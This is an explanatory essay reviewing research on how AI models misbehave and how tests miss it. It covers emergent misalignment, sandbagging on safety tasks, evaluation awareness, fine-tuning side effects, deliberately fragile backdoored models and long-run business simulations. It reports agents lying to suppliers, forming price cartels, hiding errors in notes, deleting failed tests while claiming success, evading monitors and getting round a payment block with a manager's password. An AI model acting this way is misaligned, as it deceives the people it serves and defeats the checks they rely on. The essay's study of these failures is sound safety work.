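Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues released the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant introduces security holes without mentioning them. When asked open questions about other subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should rule over people. It gave such answers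 about 20% of the time on a set of questions chosen to bring them out, while the original GPT-4o practically never did. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was just as insecure, but the model trained on it didn't become misaligned in this way. Models apparently generalise from what the examples imply about the assistant, which fits the idea that training selects a character.

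At a failure rate of 20%, someone who asked the model five of the chosen questions would have a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. When the training examples contained insecure code only after a particular trigger, the model misbehaved only when the trigger was present, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem.

Hunter and colleagues review several follow-ups. Two groups found that bad behaviour spreads less when the training prompts explicitly ask for it, perhaps because the model then has less reason to change its general character. Another group found that emergently misaligned models tend to describe themselves as misaligned, so asking a model about itself may help detect misalignment. This doesn't always work, since the dispatcher models in the midtraining study endorsed the Charter while choosing the cheapest crew.

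A model can also keep misbehaving without taking on a misaligned persona. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, researchers at OpenAI, studied part of o3's training in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). The model often misbehaved in their tests, but they found no case where it took on the kind of misaligned persona that training on insecure code produces. A developer who looked only for that persona would have missed the misbehaviour.

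### How training for one trait changes others

Emergent misalignment starts from bad examples. Hunter and colleagues studied training for any trait, good or bad, and measured the side effects. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy and power-seeking, and used four methods to strengthen one trait at a time:

- They told the model in its instructions to show the trait.
- They put eight examples of the trait in the prompt.
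- They fine-tuned the model on 50 such examples.
- They used reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for answers that showed more of the trait.

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though not every method was used on every model. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 on all 24 traits. To compare changes, the researchers converted each score, written as a fraction *q*, to ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). On this scale a rise from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%, so changes in rare behaviour stay visible. They then divided by each trait's standard deviation.

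The average side effect was about a quarter the size of the intended effect. Side effects also tended to be larger when the intended effect was larger. A quarter is modest for any one trait, but each attempt to change one trait affects up to 23 others, and some harmless-sounding training strengthened traits that a developer would want to suppress. These are the clearest cases from fine-tuning, averaged over the three models:

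| Trait the researchers trained | Trait that also rose | Rise, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | 1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | 0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | 0.56 |

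In hindsight, it makes some sense that a more cooperative model does more of what people ask, including harmful things. But someone reasoning from human psychology would predict the opposite, because cooperative people tend to be kinder. If a company fine-tuned its payments agent to cooperate better with suppliers, it might also make the agent more helpful to a fraudster.

Hunter and colleagues tried to predict the side effects of fine-tuning in several ways. They measured success with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted effects come in exactly the right order and 0 if the prediction is no use:

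| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the measured side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| The average effect of training the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Instructions to the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecast | About 0.35 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |

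Running the experiment on another model predicts the rankings best, but it accounts for only about half of their variation (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the trait definitions and test questions but not the results, account for about an eighth.

The 0.58 for training on other traits means that many side effects have little to do with the trait a developer chooses. Hunter and colleagues call this common change "drift". In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift pointed back towards the base model, and its correlation with the difference between the base and post-trained versions was 0.88. Training on neutral examples, meant to teach no particular trait, also made this model show somewhat less concern for the user. Further training seems to undo part of what post-training achieved, even when nobody intends it to, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to give a model a good character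 once and then adapt it freely.

The findings have several limits. Each combination of model, method and trait had only one training run, so chance may explain some individual effects, although those in the first table were positive in all three models. The scores came from one AI judge. A second judge's scores on 1,200 answers correlated with the first's at 0.92, but people made only spot checks. The examples also showed traits other than the intended one, and some traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, overlap by nature. Most importantly for agents, the models were tested on fairly short written answers, not on long tasks in which they controlled resources such as money.

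### Predicting side effects from inside a model

Measurements inside the model might predict side effects better than descriptions of traits do. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained four base models from two families, with about 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. They then gave the models 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions.

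Suppose a model follows a value in a fraction *a* of its scenarios before training on some other value, and in a fraction *a*′ afterwards. The researchers defined the side effect *G* as

*G* = (*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*) if *a*′ ≥ *a*, and (*a*′ − *a*)/*a* if *a*′ < *a*

If training a model to be loyal raises its honesty from 60% to 80%, *G* is 0.5, because that is half of the possible improvement. If honesty falls from 60% to 30%, *G* is −0.5.

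Similarity in meaning between the descriptions of two values, as measured by a standard language-processing method, was almost useless for predicting these side effects, with a correlation of 0.05. A better method compares a model's internal activity when it processes answers that follow a value with its activity when it processes answers that oppose it. The difference gives a direction in the model's activity, called a persona vector, and two values with similar persona vectors should affect each other more. The best methods based on internal activity reached a correlation of 0.45. A similarity measure could reach at most about 0.89, because it gives a pair of values the same score in both directions, while training on one value can affect a second more than the reverse.

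People judge from the wording of a company's constitution whether its values fit together. Given the 0.05 figure, they may learn little this way about how the values will interact in training, though a thoughtful reader may notice more than an automatic comparison of descriptions does. Examples matter too, because the predictions improved considerably when the researchers used the same language-processing method to compare sample answers instead of descriptions.

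Liu and colleagues also found that different models organise the values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84 between their maps of which values resemble which. This agrees with Hunter and colleagues' finding that one model's side effects help predict another's. A developer could therefore try a change on a small model before training a large one, though neither study included the largest commercial models. The 0.45 can't be compared directly with Claude's 0.35 because the two studies used different traits, training and scores.

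Together, the studies indicate that good conduct spreads beyond the training examples, but not in the way its description would suggest. Developers can partly predict how it will spread, but not well enough to skip testing the result.

### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose the payments company gives its agent 10,000 test invoices and the agent handles every one as intended. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5%:

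(1 − *p*)<sup>10,000</sup> = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10,000</sup> ≈ 0.0003

So the company can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails on fewer than about 0.03% of such invoices. For any large number of clean trials *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*:

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million payments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
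| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Rare disasters therefore need enormous tests. Even 300 misdirected payments in a million could ruin a small firm if they were large enough.

Longer jobs make this problem worse. If each of the 10,000 trials tested one step and the true failure rate was 0.03% per step, a 200-step job would go wrong about 6% of the time, assuming that steps fail independently and that one failure spoils the job.

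The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the company made its 10,000 invoices by changing the names and sums in 100 templates, and the agent handles either all versions of a template or none. The company then has only 100 independent trials, and the limit is about 3%.

The most important assumption is that the test invoices resemble those in real use. Suppose that 1% of next year's invoices are of a kind the test never included. The agent could fail on every one of these, because the test provides no evidence of how it handles them. The upper limit on the failure rate for all invoices is then about 1.03%, more than 30 times the limit for the familiar kind. Repeating the same test a million times would only lower this limit to about 1%, because the test would still leave out the new kind.

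Single-question tests also leave out much of real use. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper, published on 13 November 2026, in which Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in practice. A model may refuse a harmful request at first, then agree after the user has gradually changed the context or rephrased the request several times. Anthropic wants tests that follow a conversation as it develops. The same concern applies to agents, as the failures of OpenAI's long-horizon model showed, because a test that stops after ten minutes can't reveal what an agent does after an hour.

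### Why a clean record may not survive an update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that no amount of questioning can establish how a model will behave after further training.

The paper calls a model statically aligned if it never produces any of the question-and-answer pairs on a forbidden list. It calls a model robust to a set of training examples if the model stays aligned after one training step of any size on those examples. Its theorem shows that, except in degenerate cases, a model can be statically aligned without being robust, whatever the forbidden pairs and training examples. The theorem also shows that even unlimited questioning can't distinguish a robust model from one that isn't.

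Two versions of a network can produce identical answers but respond differently to training. Consider a tiny network that multiplies its input *x* by two numbers, *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>. In one version, both numbers are 1. In the other, *w*<sub>1</sub> is 10 and *w*<sub>2</sub> is 0.1. Both versions return *x* unchanged, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

Now train each version for one step on an example that says an input of 1 should give 0.9. The usual training rule changes each number in proportion to the error, the input and the *other* number. With a step size of 0.1, the results are:

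| Version | *w*<sub>1</sub> after the step | *w*<sub>2</sub> after the step | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 9.999 | 0 | 0 |

The first version moves slightly towards 0.9. In the second, the large number causes a large change in the small one, and the network now returns 0 for every input. Bakman and colleagues' proof applies the same idea to whole layers of a network. A wide layer has so many adjustable numbers that someone can choose them to produce a particular forbidden answer after the update, and larger networks can hide more such answers.

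To see whether this is possible in real language models, they deliberately trained fragile versions of two small ones, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The training rewarded good answers before an update and bad ones after it. They then applied a single training step on 32 harmless examples. This table shows the share of safe answers that the Llama models gave to a standard set of harmful requests:

| Examples in the update | Ordinary model | Fragile model |
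|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The 32 examples used to build the fragile model | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Others from the same collection | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| A different collection of instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| School mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

Before it was updated, the fragile model looked nearly as safe as the ordinary one. It was almost completely unsafe after most of the updates, but it stayed mostly safe after an update that trained it on mathematics problems.

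The researchers built these traps on purpose and leave open whether ordinary training ever produces anything similar. The ordinary Llama model stayed about as safe after every one-step update, which is mildly reassuring. The drift that Hunter and colleagues report is more gradual and is better evidence of what happens without sabotage. The theorem matters more if an attacker might have tampered with a model, because a company that downloads and tests the model can't rule out a trap by questioning it.

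The theorem doesn't rule out testing the updated model before using it. Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, which seems right. This is practical for a company that updates its payments agent twice a year, but it would be much less so for an agent that learned from every invoice, because each payment would come from an untested version.

### Models that recognise a test

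A test can also mislead if the model behaves differently because it realises it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research ran into this problem in a 2025 study that aimed to reduce covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. They trained models to reason about written principles against such conduct before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions by the o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across varied tests.

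However, the models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the new training made such remarks more common. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions rose when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and fell when they added some. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better when they suspected a test.

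Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI looked for the origin of these remarks in a stretch of o3's training that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. Over that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment exercises. They call the wider habit of reasoning about how an exercise is graded, rewarded or monitored "metagaming". Metagaming helps in training because a model that correctly guesses what is rewarded tends to earn more reward.

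Metagaming, or reasoning about the test itself, doesn't necessarily improve behaviour. In several tests, it became much more common during training while the rate of misconduct stayed high. It also makes good results hard to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of that training period and the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the test, and the researchers couldn't yet tell which.

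Growing capability seems to make the problem worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, invented data and obstacles that look like part of a test. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may therefore look artificial to the next. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) says that models can recognise even simulations based on real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

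### Models that did worse in tests than in real use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that models which recognised a test behaved worse than they normally would, the opposite of what one might expect. They compared how six models responded to warnings during long tasks in a safety test with how the same models behaved in comparable moments of real use, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

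All six models respected warnings less often in test cases than in real ones, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

Success depended on how a model interpreted the test. When it correctly identified the test as one of respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it mistook the test for one of resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. That mistake is understandable, because a warning in the middle of a task may look like planted text, and a model that expects a trick will ignore it.

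These figures alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, since a model may make wrong guesses on harder cases. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment, in which telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its behaviour. Telling it the correct purpose improved its behaviour substantially, and telling it a wrong one made its behaviour substantially worse.

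The study included only six models, and its test cases only approximately matched real ones, so some of the gap may reflect easier cases in real use. But the experiment makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to poor matching. Together with the 2025 study, it also shows that evaluation awareness can either raise or lower test results. A developer could subtract ten points if test scores were always ten points too high, but no fixed correction works when the error depends on what each model infers about each test.

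The way a task is described can change an AI system's behaviour even when nobody mentions a test. In an experiment quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as work to improve capabilities. The model met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on tasks described as safety research and about 16% on the others. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half.

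OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem in their own work with the model, which added needless steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of those sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and the monitors didn't flag misalignment. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said there was no evidence of a strategy. He suggested that the model treats such tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. Tests on ordinary coding alone would have missed the problem, but the matched tasks exposed it. If both versions of a matched task look equally artificial, the artificiality alone can't explain a difference in the model's behaviour between them.

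### What tests are still good for

A test can give the wrong failure rate and still rank models correctly. OpenAI found that models that scored better on the warnings test tended to respect warnings more often in real use. A company choosing between two payments agents could reasonably prefer the one with the better score, even if it didn't trust either score to predict the actual failure rate.

The newest models also show low rates of some known failures. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in 2026 with 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of the results. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without really doing the task:

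| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to measurement error. They suggest that greater capability doesn't inevitably lead to reward hacking, because some of the most capable models do it least. The results also come from an organisation that doesn't develop the models and says it funds its public evaluations itself.

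A low rate of one kind of failure is weak evidence about other kinds. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best model at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, where attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, but the company's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the bottom of the table above. The reward-hacking test has only 25 scenarios. If those were a random sample of all the situations that tempt a model to cheat, a model that never cheated in the test might still cheat in up to 11% of such situations, by the same calculation as for the invoices. Developers have also known about reward hacking for years and train against it, so a low rate shows that they can suppress a known failure but is weaker evidence about failures nobody has noticed.

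OpenAI combines fixed tests with observation of models during training and in use, and gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. Infobae reports that these auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. An auditor that adapts its search can reach situations that no one wrote into a fixed test, though the model may recognise the auditor, just as it may recognise a fixed test.

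Records of real use avoid most of that difficulty. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, the research organisation that later began an assessment at OpenAI. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. These rates apply to the agents and users in those records, and they exclude any behaviour the investigators didn't look for or couldn't recognise. They are still more directly useful to a company than most test scores, because the agents were doing ordinary work. But such records exist only after people have started to rely on the agents, so a company still has to use tests and forecasts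 for future conditions.

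## Whether more capable systems fail consistently or erratically

A failure rate doesn't show whether the failures have anything in common. Suppose the payments agent sends one payment in a hundred to the wrong account. The errors may be random, or they may happen every time the agent processes a certain kind of invoice, and the company needs different safeguards for each. It can guard against random errors by having the agent work out each payment several times and holding any payment on which the attempts disagree. But if the agent always makes the same mistake on the same invoice, the attempts will agree and the payment will go through. The company then has to find the cause, and if the agent is pursuing an aim of its own, it may try to get around the next safeguard too.

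Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns consistent failure, in which a very capable system skilfully pursues the wrong goal. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that this worry assumes "supercoherent" behaviour. Humans are apparently the cleverest creatures, yet they often act inconsistently and undermine their own plans. He called them a "hot mess" and suggested that AI systems might be one too.

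### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They put the same question to the same model many times, usually at least 30, and split the model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

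Suppose an agent has to choose between paying an invoice, holding it, rejecting it and asking the supplier a question, and the right choice is to hold it. Write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and add up the squared differences from the right answer. A right answer then has an error of 0 and a wrong one an error of 2, because it differs from the right answer in two places. Three agents might do as follows:

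| Agent's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds 60%, pays 20%, rejects 20% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Holds 99%, pays 1% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

The agent that is right 60% of the time has an average answer of 0.6 for holding and 0.2 each for paying and rejecting. Its bias² is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.24, and the remaining 0.56 of its error is variance. This agent makes far fewer errors than the one that always pays, but its errors are less consistent.

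Error-incoherence is easy to misread. The agent that is right 99% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.99, even though all its mistakes are identical. This is because, when there is only one way to go wrong, the formula gives the share of attempts that go right. A high value means that the model seldom repeats a mistake when asked the same question again. The mistakes can still resemble one another or serve a purpose.

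### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated attempts

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, real software problems and questions about how an AI would act, for example if people wanted to disconnect it. For most multiple-choice results, they used a logarithmic version of the split, but the squared-error version led to similar findings.

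The clearest result was that, on every task, error-incoherence was higher for the questions on which a model reasoned longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers divided the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent. When Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection in its own words, it responded differently almost every time.

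Size had a mixed effect on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all groups of general-knowledge questions. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

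The researchers found that combining up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to science questions reduced error-incoherence, as statistics predicts. Averaging ten independent attempts divides the variance by ten and leaves the bias unchanged. For the agent that is right 60% of the time, this cuts the error from 0.8 to about 0.3 and error-incoherence from 0.7 to 0.19, while the agent that always pays does not improve. The method works for decisions that an agent can draft and compare before acting, but not for actions already taken, such as sent payments.

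From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for cases where training itself rewards the wrong thing. A better model will then pursue the wrong thing more accurately, and this part of the bias could dominate as the other parts shrink.

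### What critics and the researchers disagree about

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, doesn't measure the amount of harm. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, but RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it wouldn't pursue goals contrary to his interests. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that this would still be a much better position, because any bad behaviour would be unlikely to be consistent across copies of the model or over time.

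That reply works if rare errors differ from one another, but not for the agent in the table that goes wrong 1% of the time and makes the same error each time it does. If a company ran 100,000 copies of that agent on the same invoice, about 1,000 would make the same wrong payment.

RobertM also disputes the paper's emphasis on size, because larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. With Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. In reply, Sohl-Dickstein cites the small networks and a survey in which some people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent. RobertM has the better case for predicting what language models will do. The survey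 measured opinions, and the small networks had a single simple task, so neither should outweigh the results from actual language models.

Another co-author conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for the quantity. The team revised its blog post to explain that the measure concerns only the share of error due to variance, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

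*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding that longer attempts scatter more. A long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one, so the scatter might come from the questions rather than the models. When the hot mess researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length by itself made models erratic, a larger budget should have increased it. Long reasoning therefore looks more like a warning sign of erratic behavior than a cause of it. The payments company could send a decision to a person whenever the agent takes unusually long over it.

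The most serious limitation is that the tests may miss hidden aims. RobertM says the paper assumes away models that deliberately deceive their testers. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model would show up as bias, because it would repeatedly cause the same unwanted outcome. This is true by definition, but the tests would have to include a situation in which the model acts on its aim. A hidden aim of stealing money would give a model no reason to answer chemistry questions wrongly. The researchers could measure bias only on tasks with known right answers, and such tasks are poorly suited to finding unknown aims.

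The models are also from 2025, and agents now work for far longer. Sohl-Dickstein argues that measured trends in model errors often extend from toy systems to much larger ones, and predict better than thought experiments. Trends in overall error have a good record, but the trend in error-incoherence with model size has a much shorter one and is noisy on the hardest questions, where it matters most.

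### How a model drifts from its usual character

Asking a model the same question many times shows how its answers vary, but not how one conversation changes it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for such changes inside three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their method had four steps:

1. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a pirate and a ghost, and asked it 240 questions in each role.
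2. They averaged the model's internal activity over the answers in which it really played the role. This gave one long list of numbers, or vector, for each role.
3. They did the same for answers that the model gave as its ordinary self, the Assistant.
4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the Assistant's vector. The result is a direction in the model's activity, which they call the Assistant Axis.

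A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its usual character. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the Assistant end, it took on human identities, inventing a birthplace or years of work experience. Pushed further, the models often became mystical and theatrical.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about the nature of AI. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

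A model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just said, so a model that has drifted might come back when the conversation returns to ordinary work. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where a model's next answer fell on the axis, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Distance from the Assistant also doesn't by itself determine how harmful a model's answers are. A model playing an angel was about as far away as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

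To keep a model near its usual character, Lu and colleagues proposed activation capping. While the model is running, a program changes its internal activity *h* at certain layers according to

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the position to 5.

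Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that give a model the role of someone willing to do harm, and it did not lower scores on four tests of ability. Without capping, these prompts worked 65% to 88% of the time, so at least a quarter of them would still succeed with it.

The remedy, capping, can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that limits set with English text do not transfer to other languages. A model's normal position in another language can fall below the English limit, so capping would alter a model that was behaving normally.

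The results are fairly reassuring for the payments agent, since bounded technical tasks kept the models steady. But having a job to do doesn't guarantee that a model stays steady. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Claudius, an AI that ran a vending machine at Anthropic's offices. Early on, it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let staff talk it into steep discounts. Nobody appears to have measured Claudius's position on an axis, but its invented human identity resembles what Lu and colleagues produced by pushing Qwen away from the Assistant.

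### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs, the company that helped set up that machine, also tests models on a simulated version. Petersson (2025) reported in *Vending-Bench* that even the best models sometimes failed erratically on long runs. They misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or fell into "meltdown" loops about irrelevant matters, and they rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly connected to when a model's working memory filled up.

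In the current, harder version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It has to find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, and a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The most successful models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result.

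The best models no longer fall apart, but several of them cheat. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these results for single-player runs, along with conduct from those runs and from games in which several models compete:

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
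| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels about thirty times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

To separate lies from mistakes, Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's working memory at the time, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had asked for and not received. The competing supplier matched the false price.

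These lies served the goal in the models' instructions, under which only the bank balance at the end of the year counted. They weren't random, and they didn't obviously come from a hidden aim. They are closest to the exception that Hägele and colleagues made for a badly specified goal, which a more capable model pursues more effectively. Nobody told the models to lie, though, and lying evidently wasn't necessary to succeed in this test, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most without it.

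Some of the misconduct was also quite consistent. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. If forming a cartel is the only error counted, the squared-error formula gives an error-incoherence of 0.25. For Opus 5, which formed cartels in all six games, it gives 0. These values are rough because the samples are much smaller than the 30 that Hägele and colleagues wanted, but they are far from what would be expected of a system whose failures have no common direction.

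Behavior changed from one model to the next without a steady trend. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. Fable 5, announced soon afterwards, again negotiated deceptively, which Opus 4.8 had largely stopped doing. A company that updates its agent therefore can't assume that the new version will keep the old one's faults or be free of them.

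Evaluation awareness is a problem in the simulation too. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology article, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled details of the paper about it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it ranked 12th. Its suspicion lasted all year and caused the poor result, which makes this a consistent failure of judgement, with no sign of a wrong aim.

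### Whether systems drift into misalignment in use

Some people think that any deployed AI system will gradually become misaligned. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, called such drift "the default", arguing that a system's internal representations and incentives keep shifting once it is in use.

The numbers that make up a trained network stay the same in use unless the developer trains it further, so a year of work doesn't wear down the character of an unchanged payments agent that starts fresh each morning. Its behaviour can still change because the invoices, tools or people it deals with have changed, and Lu and colleagues showed that it can change within a single conversation. Updates alter the network, and Hunter and colleagues found in fine-tuning experiments that even neutral training can undo some earlier training.

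An agent's conduct can also change through its notes. Grok 4.7 sometimes received the same shipment twice, and it wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide this. An agent can reread such a decision on every later day, so a choice it might have made only occasionally becomes a habit, even though its network hasn't changed. The same thing can happen across agents that share messages, as in the attack on Hugging Face, when hundreds of agents adopted one plan.

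The company can therefore take the easy precaution of inspecting or clearing the agent's notes at intervals, as long as it keeps the facts the agent needs.

### Both kinds of failure in one system

A system can be consistent in what it is trying to do and erratic in how it does it. Suppose the company runs the same test 100 times, blocking a payment each time. The agent should ask a person for permission, but it never does. Instead, it splits the payment 40 times, uses a manager's password 30 times and changes the spending limit 30 times.

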